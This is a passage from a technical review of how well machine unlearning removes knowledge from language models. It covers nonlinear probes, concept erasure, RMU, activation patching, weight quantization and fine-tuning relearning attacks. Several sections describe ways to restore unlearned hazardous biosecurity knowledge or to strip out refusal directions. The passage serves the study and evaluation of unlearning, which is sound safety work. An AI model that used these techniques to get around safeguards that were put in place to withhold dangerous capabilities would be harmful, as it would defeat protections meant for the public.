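The method uses R-LACE to remove one direction in the expanded space. An MLP then learns to edit the original vectors so that their expanded features match the erased ones. Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to gender in word vectors. Before the edit, classifiers using each kernel predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. The table shows how well three kinds of classifier still predicted it afterwards.

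| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel, same settings | Polynomial kernel, other settings | MLP with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 97% |

The first row is close to a null result for a linear probe, yet an MLP recovered gender from the same vectors almost perfectly. In the second row, protection against one polynomial kernel failed against another with different settings, which is more surprising. Combining several kernels gave no better protection. Ravfogel and colleagues found no single expanded space that contains all the information about gender, though they had hypothesised that one exists and that erasing gender there would defeat every classifier.

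Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain the failure in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Making a concept linearly unreadable in one expanded space stops only classifiers that are linear in that space. Their method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between expanded features of the hidden state and expanded features of the label. Without expansion, HSIC is zero exactly when the ordinary covariance is zero, which is the condition for linear guardedness. With a suitably rich expansion, it is zero only when the hidden state and the label are statistically independent, in which case no classifier can beat a constant guess.

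The Obliviator paper tested erasure of gender or race on three datasets, training several nonlinear classifiers each time and reporting the most accurate. After erasure with the best earlier method, that classifier still scored 12 to 14 points above chance with a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance with the ordinary frozen BERT. Obliviator reduced the best classifier's accuracy to roughly chance in all of these tests, though a classifier that wasn't tried might still do better.

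Other recent work is more cautious about how far the problem is solved. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls it largely open. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, object that earlier nonlinear methods leave it uncertain whether a concept has gone or has only become harder to recover. They prove that an eraser removes the concept completely and keeps everything else if two conditions hold:

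- The erased vector is independent of the concept.
- A decoder that receives the erased vector and the concept's value can rebuild the original vector exactly.

The proof assumes that the rest of the information in the vector is already independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealisation, and that training on a finite sample may not satisfy the two conditions.

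### How often the richer probe wins

Concept erasure removes the linear signal by design, so it doesn't show how often ordinary language models store information in a form that linear probes miss. Direct comparisons mostly find small differences. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that linear and nonlinear probes performed about equally well on average across 247 tasks about word forms. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) found that linear probes generally did slightly worse than MLPs on grammatical tasks. *More than Correlation* (2023) found a larger gap when probing two language models for the locations of places. Its linear probes were far less accurate than its nonlinear ones, contrary to an earlier study of geographical knowledge.

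Such comparisons seem to be scarce for language models unlearned on the WMDP or TOFU data. Li et al. and Jang et al. both got their null results for RMU with linear probes. Rupa and Andy tried eight families of classifier, but on memorised text. It is therefore an open question whether an MLP could pick out the correct answers from an RMU model's hidden states, and results from image classifiers, erased word vectors or ordinary language models can't settle it.

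### Othello-GPT and the wrong label

The best-known case of a nonlinear probe succeeding where a linear one failed comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in Othello from the list of moves so far. The network never received a picture of the board. The researchers then probed its hidden states for whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, and an MLP did much better.

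The researchers also checked that the MLP was not reconstructing the board by itself. On an untrained copy of the network with random weights, it got about 26% of squares wrong, hardly better than the linear probe. The MLP was therefore reading information that training had put into the hidden states. Further experiments that edited the hidden states supported the view that the network represented the board, and the obvious conclusion was that it did so nonlinearly.

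Neel Nanda and colleagues overturned that conclusion in 2023 by changing the labels. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by whether it was black or white. With these labels, linear probes could recover the board state.

Simple algebra shows why the first labels failed. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black, is

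$$c = m\,t$$

This is the XOR pattern again. Suppose the hidden state has one direction for $m$ and another for $t$, and that each player is about to move equally often, whoever owns the disc. For black discs $m$ equals $t$, and for white discs it equals $-t$, so $m$ averages zero for both colours. The mean hidden state is then the same for both, and a linear probe for colour finds nothing. An MLP can recover colour by computing the product of $m$ and $t$. A linear probe fitted only to positions where Black is about to move could also recover it, because in those positions colour and ownership are the same.

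Othello-GPT is often cited as evidence that linear probes miss information. They did miss some there, because of the labels the researchers had chosen. The same could happen on a multiple-choice test of an unlearned model. A probe trained to predict the letter of the correct answer might fail even though the hidden states have a direction that marks an option as true wherever it appears in the list. Changing the label takes little work and is worth trying before concluding that the knowledge is gone or has taken a nonlinear form.

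### When the probe supplies the answer

There is a serious objection to treating a nonlinear probe's success as evidence about the model. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that a hidden state is computed from the input, so it can't hold more Shannon information about a label than the input does:

$$I(h; Z) \leq I(x; Z)$$

As probes become more powerful, their accuracy at predicting the label $Z$ from the hidden state $h$ depends less on what the model has computed and more on what can be computed from the input $x$. With unlimited capacity and unlimited examples, a probe tests only whether $h$ preserves the information in $x$.

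This effect is large in image unlearning. A probe trained on labelled photographs of airplanes can learn to recognize airplanes itself, as long as the network passes on enough of the image. This is why the retrained networks scored so far above chance in both studies of unlearned image classifiers, although they had never trained on the forgotten class.

Facts are different, because a question about a virus doesn't display its answer. But the question determines which option is correct, so in Shannon's terms it carries full information about the answer. A predictor that already encoded all of virology could therefore score 100% using any hidden state from which it could reconstruct the question and its options, even if the model had never been trained on text about viruses.

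Complete nonlinear guardedness is therefore the wrong goal for factual unlearning. If the hidden states were independent of the correct answer, they could no longer identify the question and its options. Simai and colleagues' assumption fails here because the information the model should keep, including what it needs to read the question, determines the answer it should lose. They say that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are then incompatible. A useful test must instead limit what the probe can learn, so that any success on new facts has to come from the model.

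A probe doesn't start with the answers, but it can still learn a good deal from its training examples. It may memorise answers that recur in the test set, or learn that correct options tend to be longer than wrong ones. If several questions concern the same virus, the answer to one may help it predict the answer to another. A nonlinear probe can exploit these patterns more fully than a linear one, so without a baseline, its higher accuracy might reflect only what it learned in training.

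### Control tasks, held-out facts and reference models

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In their tasks, each word type receives a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's label. The difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity. A probe that scores 97% on part-of-speech tags and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points.

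*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which contains Nadaf's steering experiment, shows how this check can change a conclusion. One task was to recover an object's colour from the hidden states of six models. The MLP's ten best guesses included the right word 82% to 88% of the time on this task and 88% to 99% of the time on the control task, where it scored at least as high in every model. Without the control, the paper would have reported that colour was readable in all six. There are few common colours, so ten guesses probably cover most of them whatever the hidden state contains.

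Hewitt and Liang also argued that linear probes are more selective than nonlinear ones, and many researchers prefer them for that reason. However, *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) describes the claim that linear probes memorise less as debated, citing Pimentel and colleagues among others. In its experiments, MLPs outperformed the linear probe, and adding a second hidden layer improved the results almost not at all. Restricting the probe is a poor way to prevent false positives in a test of unlearning, because an attacker can use any classifier that works. It is better to allow expressive probes and measure what they learn themselves.

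A control task with random labels can reveal memorising, but random labels contain no real regularities, so the task won't reveal a probe that has learned to prefer long answers. Testing on held-out facts deals with more of the problem. The training and test questions must concern different facts, because a probe can reuse a memorised answer when a test question paraphrases a training question. It is safer still to keep all questions about a given virus or fictitious author on the same side of the split.

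The retrained reference deals with what remains. If long options tend to be correct, the same probe can use that pattern on a model that never saw the forget set, and the advantage cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other:

$$\text{excess} = \text{accuracy on the unlearned model} - \text{accuracy on the retrained reference}$$

Both scores must come from the same type of probe, fitted separately to each model on the same questions. Subtraction is imperfect because a damaged model may pass on less of the input than the reference model. Its score can then fall below the reference score for reasons unrelated to forgetting, as happened with the badly damaged networks in Yu and colleagues' study.

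WMDP lacks the true reference that TOFU has. One substitute is to write questions in the same style about invented facts, which no model can know, and measure how well a probe does on them. This shows how well a probe can do from the question format alone, but not how much a model could infer from the general biology it was supposed to keep.

### What a nonlinear null would add

If an MLP also does no better on the unlearned model than on the reference, while the same setup easily recovers the facts from the original model, then simple nonlinear codes, such as XOR or a difference in spread, become much less likely at the layer and token position tested. The result on the original model shows that the probe had enough data and trained properly.

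*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) used a nonlinear probe in this way, though on a model that had not been unlearned. Linear probes had recovered little about spatial relations, such as whether one object is to the left of another, from the last token of captions in the image-and-text model CLIP. An MLP raised the final layer's score only from 0.066 to 0.086, while a linear probe on a list of the caption's words reached 0.359. Together with results from probes at the relation word's token, this suggested that the relation was lost before the last token rather than encoded there nonlinearly. But the MLP also did worse than logistic regression on the word lists, so a study that reports only a nonlinear probe can miss information that a linear one would find.

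When an MLP probe fails, another classifier may still succeed. In the kernel experiments, a small change of settings raised accuracy from 59% to 98%. Trying a wide range of classifiers helps, but no finite experiment can exclude them all. Akbari and colleagues point out that sufficiently complex functions will find an association in any finite sample, even between independent variables. They therefore restrict their measure of dependence to smooth functions and assume that any real dependence is smooth too. Encryption is designed to violate that assumption, and an unlearning method might also violate it unintentionally if it scrambled the forgotten material in some consistent way.

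As in Nadaf's steering experiment, the model may also be able to use information that an MLP can't extract. And a nonlinear probe's failure to find a fact, like a linear probe's, depends on the inputs. If a question doesn't make the model retrieve the fact, no classifier can recover it from the resulting hidden states, even if the weights still store it.

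## Knowledge stored in the weights that the activations do not show

A model that still stores a fact but no longer retrieves it can defeat every probe, however flexible.

### A memory behind a gate

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Its memory is a function $m(x)$, which equals 1 if the answer to question $x$ is yes and −1 if it is no. One further parameter, the gate $g$, multiplies the memory before it reaches the hidden state:

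$$h(x) = \big(q(x),\; g\,m(x)\big)$$

Here $q(x)$ records the wording of the question. With $g = 1$, a linear probe can read the answer to every question from the last component. If unlearning sets $g$ to 0, that component is zero for every question, leaving only the wording. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can then do better than guessing on questions outside its training set. The weights that compute $m(x)$ still hold all 1,000 answers, and setting $g$ back to 1 restores them all.

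The gate doesn't have to close completely. If $g$ is 0.001 and the last component also contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best threshold is right 50.4% of the time. A researcher would need more than 60,000 test questions to reliably distinguish this accuracy from chance.

Fine-tuning can open this gate. Let the model's probability of answering yes be $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(a\,g\,m(x))$ with $a$ positive, and let $y$ be 1 for yes and 0 for no. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the gate is

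$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = (p - y)\,a\,m(x)$$

At $g = 0$ the model gives $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and the derivative is $-a/2$ whether the answer is yes or no. A training step on any single fact therefore raises $g$ and improves the model's answers to the other 999. This fails if $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(r)$ and $r is well below zero, because a small change to $r$ then leaves $g$ at zero. The gradient vanishes, so ordinary fine-tuning of $r$ has no effect, although directly editing that one parameter would still restore all 1,000 facts.

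### How RMU blanks the hidden states

RMU is the closest well-studied counterpart to the gate. Li and colleagues choose one layer $\ell$, which is layer 7 for Zephyr-7B, and draw a random vector $u$ of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training. A constant $c$, set to 6.5 for this model, determines how far to push. The forget loss penalises the distance between the hidden state of each forget-set token and the target $c\,u$:

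$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\ell(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\Big]$$

The retain loss penalises any departure from the original model's hidden states on retain-set text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\ell(t) - h_\ell^{\text{orig}}(t) \rVert^2\Big]$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, with $\alpha = 1200$ for Zephyr-7B. Neither term depends on an answer or the next token. Li and colleagues updated only the MLPs in layers 5, 6 and 7 and searched over runs of 150 to 500 steps.

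If the forget loss reached zero, every token of every forget-set passage would have the same hidden state at layer 7. The later layers would receive identical vectors for every passage, so nothing they computed could depend on the passage's content. Training only approaches this state, because the retain loss counteracts the forget loss and the unlearned topics share much of their language with ordinary text.

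RMU changes only layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, so the other 29 still store whatever facts they stored before unlearning. Hidden states before layer 5 are also identical to the original model's, so a probe there must score the same before and after unlearning, and its failure is not evidence that unlearning removed anything. The layers after layer 7 keep their original weights but receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

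Li and colleagues first steered hidden states toward a direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance, but found that the benefit came from making the vectors longer and that a random direction worked as well. Adding one large constant vector to every hidden state would not by itself defeat a linear probe, because the probe's intercept $b$ can cancel it. But a transformer layer of this kind rescales its input to a standard size before using it. If the constant is 100 times as long as the part that identifies the question, that part makes up about 1% of the rescaled input. The later layers may then fail to retrieve the answer, in which case a probe on those layers fails too.

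### Clearing the junk

Li and colleagues trained their near-chance probes on fairly little data, about 640 examples (half of the 1,273 biosecurity questions) for hidden states with 4,096 components. But Jang and colleagues also probed the original Zephyr-7B, and the answers they could read there were missing after RMU. The answers could be missing from the hidden states because RMU destroyed them or because the later layers never retrieved them.

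Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai investigated this in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), an informal note on a few days' work. They found that RMU floods the residual stream with what they call "junk" when the text is hazardous, which makes the model incoherent. To clear it, they removed a single direction from the hidden states. If $r$ is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the edit is

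$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

They took $r$ from the difference between the unlearned and original models' average hidden states on forget-set prompts. After the edit, the model was mostly coherent again on hazardous topics and recovered a significant proportion, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge.

The edit is the same for every prompt and only deletes information, so it cannot have supplied the answers. The hidden states must still have carried enough of the question for the later layers to look up the answers. Li and colleagues probed for the answer itself, which the model had not yet computed. Arditi and Chughtai also describe a deeper mechanism that keeps the remaining knowledge inaccessible after the junk is gone. Their experiment does not show whether RMU erased this knowledge or blocked it in some other way.

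In an informal replication in August 2026 on a Llama-3-8B model unlearned with RMU, removing the corresponding direction raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 28.0% to 53.9%, compared with 73.2% before unlearning. Removing random directions had no comparable effect. The accuracy gain overstates what the model could explain. In a small sample of questions where the edit changed the model's answer, its written reasoning supported the correct option only 40% of the time and was contradictory or incoherent 37% of the time.

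The same experiments tested whether the models retained the knowledge but refused to answer. Earlier work had traced refusal in chat models largely to one direction in the hidden states, which researchers can remove. Removing it worked cleanly on only one of six unlearned models, a variant of RMU, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to zero. That model's accuracy on biosecurity questions did not rise, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points, so refusal was not what kept it from answering correctly.

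LUNAR redirects hidden states so that the model generates claims of ignorance. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* compared the weights before and after LUNAR and found that the change was close to rank one, so it pushed the layer's output almost entirely along one direction. Removing that direction from the layer's output restored a perfect score on the forget set. The test required the original weights, so it is more a demonstration that the rest of the network still contained the answers than a practical attack.

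### What prompts and logits add

Jang and colleagues looked for remaining knowledge in models unlearned by eight methods, through prompts with rephrased questions, translations and irrelevant filler text. They graded both the models' replies and their logits, the scores each model gave to the letters A to D. The two measures agreed closely, so refusals and garbled text were not generally masking correct answers.

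RMU is a partial exception. It gave 40% of its replies in the requested format, and about 40% of those were correct, well above the 25% expected from guessing. RMU may have disturbed the model least on those questions, so we can't assume the same accuracy on the rest. ELM gave 90% of its answers in the right format, so formatting doesn't explain why it scored so low before Hindi text was added.

The other methods mostly resisted the prompts. Like RMU, representation rerouting and PB&J, a projection-based method, kept general ability close to the original model's. Gradient difference, TAR, representation noising and a version of RMU with adversarial training scored lower on general knowledge, so part of their apparent robustness may come from general damage to the model.

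Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU removes knowledge robustly, but this is hard to reconcile with Arditi and Chughtai's result on the same base model and unlearning method. A prompt can change the hidden states only through the model's own early layers, including the three that RMU altered. Failed prompt attacks therefore show that RMU's changes are hard to get around from the input, but they provide much less evidence about what knowledge remains in the weights.

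### Patching hidden states into the original model

A test for stored knowledge should not teach the model the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, which makes it hard to tell recovery from learning. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that methods that do not change the weights can recover only knowledge the weights still hold. This reasoning applies to prompting and to removing a fixed direction, but not automatically to experiments that insert activations from another model.

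In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) tested whether an unlearned model's hidden states still contain the knowledge. They ran the unlearned model on a question with its correct answer, copied its hidden states at one layer into the original model, and let the original model's later layers finish the computation. If the copied states lack the knowledge, the probability of the correct answer falls. Copying in hidden states from a retrained reference model shows how far it should fall.

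Let $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$ and $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$ be the drops in the answer's log-probability after patching layer $\ell$ from the unlearned and retrained models. The score for one question is

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \mathrm{clip}\big(\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}},\, 0,\, \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}\big)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}}$$

where clip limits the first number to the range between the other two. The sums cover only layers where $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$ exceeds 0.05. This restriction matters because, at early layers, the original model can look up the answer itself after receiving the patch. A score of 0 means the unlearned states work as well as the original ones, and 1 means they work no better than those of a model that never saw the facts.

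Lee and colleagues scored 150 unlearned versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained to forget 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models trained on those authors from models that were not. With the settings that did best on the benchmark's other measures, RMU scored 0.667, NPO 0.619 and one form of refusal tuning only 0.251. Two of the eight methods scored above the threshold, AltPO at 0.816 and UNDIAL at 0.871. RMU's score may overstate erasure, because an abnormally large vector could disrupt the original model's later layers whatever information it contains.

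One example shows how a linear readout can miss knowledge that the next layers can use. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to an intermediate hidden state. On a question about an author's genre, it showed complete erasure at the layers examined between 7 and 13 of a refusal-tuned model, while the patching test measured only 0% to 23% erasure at those layers. A rotation of the hidden states could produce this pattern, because the logit lens cannot adjust to it. A trained linear probe can adjust to a simple rotation, so the example is weaker evidence against probes than against the logit lens.

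Patching also tests activations. In the gate model with $g = 0$, the unlearned hidden states contain only the wording of the question, like those of a retrained model, so the depth score would be 1 even though the weights still hold all 1,000 answers.

### Restoring parts of an unlearned model

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, patched in the opposite direction, from the original model into the unlearned one. They treated each MLP as a store of value vectors $v_i$, which hold content, and coefficients $m_i$, which determine how strongly the current input calls on each vector. The MLP's output is

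$$M = \sum_i m_i\,v_i$$

Each coefficient scales one value vector. Unlearning could change the vectors, the coefficients or the attention components that carry information between token positions.

Hong and colleagues used two unlearning methods, gradient difference and a form of preference optimization, on LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. For each model they chose ten well-known concepts, such as Star Wars and diabetes, and trained it to forget them using 6,000 passages per concept from pretraining text. They then restored one type of component over five neighbouring layers at a time. Their recovery score compares the next-token scores of the repaired model with those of the original over 30 generated tokens:

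$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error after repair}}{\text{squared error before repair}}$$

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with recovery below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers raised recovery to 0.8 or more, and restoring the attention outputs as well raised it above 0.9. Restoring the attention outputs alone raised it to only about 0.08 on LLaMA and 0.2 on OLMo. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the knowledge stored in the value vectors intact and changed how the model retrieves it.

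That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The restored coefficients came from the original model while it was answering the same questions, so they may already have encoded the answer. A value vector that promotes the word "Skywalker" need not contain any facts about the films if the coefficients select it at the right moment. Repairing a model that had never learned the concept would distinguish between these explanations, but Hong and colleagues had no such model. They do establish that the changes to the value vectors did not suppress the answers.

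### Rounding and pruning the weights

Quantization compresses a model by rounding each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid, so that each takes fewer bits to store. This avoids the donor problem because the rounding rule contains no facts about the forget set. If forgotten answers return after rounding, the unlearned weights must have held them.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024; ICLR 2025) tested models trained to forget news articles and books. When the unlearning method also tried to preserve general ability, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding the weights to 4 bits.

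Their explanation is that unlearning changes most weights by too little to survive the rounding. If the points on a 4-bit grid are 0.01 apart and unlearning moves a weight by 0.0002, the old and new values round to different points only about 2% of the time. An 8-bit grid over the same range is 17 times finer, which raises the proportion to about 34%. This arithmetic explains why most of the individual changes disappear, but it doesn't completely explain the recovery, because a weight that does cross a boundary moves by a whole grid step, so the average shift over many weights stays about the same.

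An informal experiment in 2026 tested quantization and pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, on Llama-3.1-8B models trained to forget TOFU authors. The original model gave correct answers an average probability of 0.992, and a retrained reference model gave them 0.104. RMU lowered this to 0.067. Rounding the RMU model's weights to 8 bits raised it only to 0.083, but rounding them to 4 bits raised it to 0.649, and pruning the smallest 20% raised it to 0.963. Gradient difference showed a similar pattern.

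SimNPO, a variant of NPO, held up better. Its figure rose from 0.088 after unlearning to 0.210 at 4 bits and 0.333 with 20% of weights pruned, though it reached 0.935 with 30% pruned. SimNPO had changed the weights two to four times as much as the other methods, which fits Zhang and colleagues' account. The pruning figures need independent confirmation because the experiment was not peer reviewed and its description misstates the number of authors in TOFU.

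### Memorised but out of reach

Compression and ablation can reveal knowledge that returns once something stops blocking it. A model can also memorise facts in a form that questions cannot retrieve, even when nobody has tried to hide them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) produced this effect in *Physics of Language Models* by training small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, including a birth date, a birth city and an employer. In the basic version, each person had one biography, and the facts always appeared in the same order.

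The models memorised the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. Accuracy on the second half was close to zero for the basic biographies. Larger models, longer pretraining and different fine-tuning settings didn't help, even when the researchers updated every weight. The models could complete a sentence from someone's biography but could not answer a direct question about the fact it contained.

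Their nearly linear probes suggest why. When training included several rewordings of each biography, or the same sentences in different orders, the hidden state at the person's name encoded the facts almost linearly, and question-answer tuning worked. With a single fixed biography per person, the information was spread over other words in the text. The model may have learned to produce a birth city after a particular name, birth date and half-finished sentence together, so a question that contains only the name would not give it the full cue.

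The timing of training on questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person still had only one biography. The models could therefore learn the same facts in an accessible form, but later fine-tuning on questions could not make facts accessible once they had been stored in an inaccessible form.

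In this extreme case, a linear probe at the name misses much of the knowledge, and fine-tuning on other people's facts fails to bring it out. The weights still contain it, since the model recites it when given the right opening words. These models had not undergone unlearning, and real pretraining data usually describes important facts in many ways. But a private individual may appear in only one document. For such a person, a probe and question-answer fine-tuning could both genuinely fail even though the model can still complete the original sentence.

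## Fine-tuning attacks on unlearned models

A fine-tuning attack changes an unlearned model's weights, so it can restore access to facts that the model still stores but that no probe can find. Fine-tuning can also teach the model facts, however, so correct answers after an attack may come from the old weights or from the new training data.

### Telling recovery from learning

If a retrained reference exists, researchers can fine-tune it in the same way. Suppose an unlearned model and a reference both start at 25% on a set of questions, and after 100 training steps the unlearned model scores 60% and the reference 40%. The reference learned what it was tested on only during those 100 steps, so the extra 20 points suggest that the unlearned model had retained some of that knowledge. If both had reached 60%, the attack would not be evidence of retained knowledge.

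Many studies of relearning speed report how many steps it took for knowledge to come back, but not how many steps a model that had never learned it would need. Slow relearning can also mislead, because some methods are designed to make fine-tuning slow, so a model can be slow to relearn facts that its weights still hold.

Another approach is to fine-tune on text that does not contain the answers. Any forgotten fact that returns must then have been in the weights already. However, it is hard to make sure that the text is uninformative. A passage of general biology will not state the answer to a question about a particular pathogen, but it might help a model rule out one of the four options.

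The held-out-fact test trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and scores it on others. This gives the attacker highly relevant training data that doesn't reveal the test answers, provided that the facts are independent.

### How the held-out-fact test works

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights that remain should give no clue as to which year is correct. With $\theta$ for the original weights, $U(\theta)$ for the unlearned ones and $Y$ for the correct answer, this means that

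$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is Shannon's mutual information. The definition applies only to details that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough sense of history can rule out the year 1500 without having learned the fact.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They split the forget set at random into a training part $T$ and a validation part $V$, and apply the unlearning method to both. The attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$ and measures its accuracy on $V$. The facts in $T$ don't reveal those in $V$, so if the model scores much better on $V$ than guessing would, the information must have come from its weights.

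The gate model from the previous section shows why training on $T$ should improve accuracy on $V$. A single parameter suppressed all 1,000 answers, so a training step on any one of them reopened the gate for the rest. If each fact had its own gate $g_i$, the loss on fact $i$ would not depend on any other gate $g_j$, and training on $T$ would leave every gate in $V$ closed even though the weights still held the answers. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limitation. High accuracy on $V$ is strong evidence that unlearning left the information in place, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that unlearning removed it. Fine-tuning can fail to recover stored facts even when nobody has tried to hide them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, facts about invented people still could not be extracted after fine-tuning on facts about other people.

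Independence is the other requirement, and the original WMDP questions don't meet it. Some are near duplicates, such as two questions about the purpose of the same file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and others use one template to test a skill. Deeb and Roger therefore built or adapted four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Why the facts are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Twentieth-century events and their dates | Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help to date the release of Pac-Man |
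| MMLU | Questions from a broad test of general knowledge | $T$ and $V$ come from different subject categories, chosen to share little information |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of the 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions | Filters removed skill-based questions and questions that resembled one another |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | A random number generator chose each year |

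In each case, the attacker trained on 628 facts and tested on 157. Models learned the facts in the first three datasets during pretraining. The birthdays are invented, so Deeb and Roger had to fine-tune the models on them before testing unlearning.

The birthdays allow a direct check of whether $T$ and $V$ are independent. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on $T$. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of that excess probably comes from reporting the best result over several training settings. The other datasets can't be checked this way because every available model learned their facts in pretraining, but their design makes substantial leakage unlikely.

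### What the attack recovered

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference, and a method they call random incorrect answer. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Random incorrect answer trains the model on statements containing the wrong options. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the attack, so a method could not pass by suppressing one format.

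RMU and gradient difference both lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After the attack, accuracy on the held-out facts returned close to its original level in all three pretrained datasets. Deeb and Roger summarise this as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

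The original model receives the same training because practice with the question format can raise its score too. For knowledge from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate above 88%.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 65%, an unlearned model that knows nothing and guesses will have a recovery rate of 38%. At a recovery rate of 88%, the unlearned model would score 57.2%, and its margin over chance would be 80% of the original's. Most of the knowledge came back even after correcting for guessing.

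Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden rather than removed. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's birth years without hiding birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and was 82% on the retain set.

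The attack raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. Taking 98% as the original model's score, the recovery rate is

$$\frac{83}{98} \approx 0.85$$

After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, their ratio is $58/73$, or about 0.79. The weights of the first half still held what they had held before, so a perfect test would have recovered everything. The attack missed about a fifth of it on the adjusted scale, which gives a rough idea of how much the test can underestimate the knowledge that remains. A probe's accuracy also depends heavily on which layer it is applied to. Hidden states up to the halfway point were identical before and after unlearning, so a probe there would have been exactly as accurate as before.

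Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods left so much information in the model only because they also had to preserve its other abilities. They applied RMU to the Years dataset with increasing strength. Even when accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, which made the model useless for ordinary purposes, the attack still restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates. RMU evidently damaged the model's ability to answer questions long before it removed the facts.

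The test can't be used for every kind of unlearning because it needs a set of nearly unrelated facts, and a skill such as programming doesn't divide into such facts. The WMDP questions are a proxy for a hazardous capability, so the results on isolated facts cover only part of what unlearning is supposed to remove.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

In the first version of Deeb and Roger's birthdays dataset, some names appeared more than once with different birth years, and the attack seemed to recover the forgotten information. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them and repeated the experiments. The corrected birthdays gave a different result from the pretrained facts. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it remained high for RMU.

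A recovery rate below 35% is close to no recovery. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that rate corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 34%, compared with 31.2% for a model with no knowledge of them. The attack worked on birthdays that RMU had unlearned and on those hidden in half of the layers, so a general weakness of the test on this dataset can't explain the low rates. The most likely explanation is that gradient difference and training on wrong answers removed most of the information.

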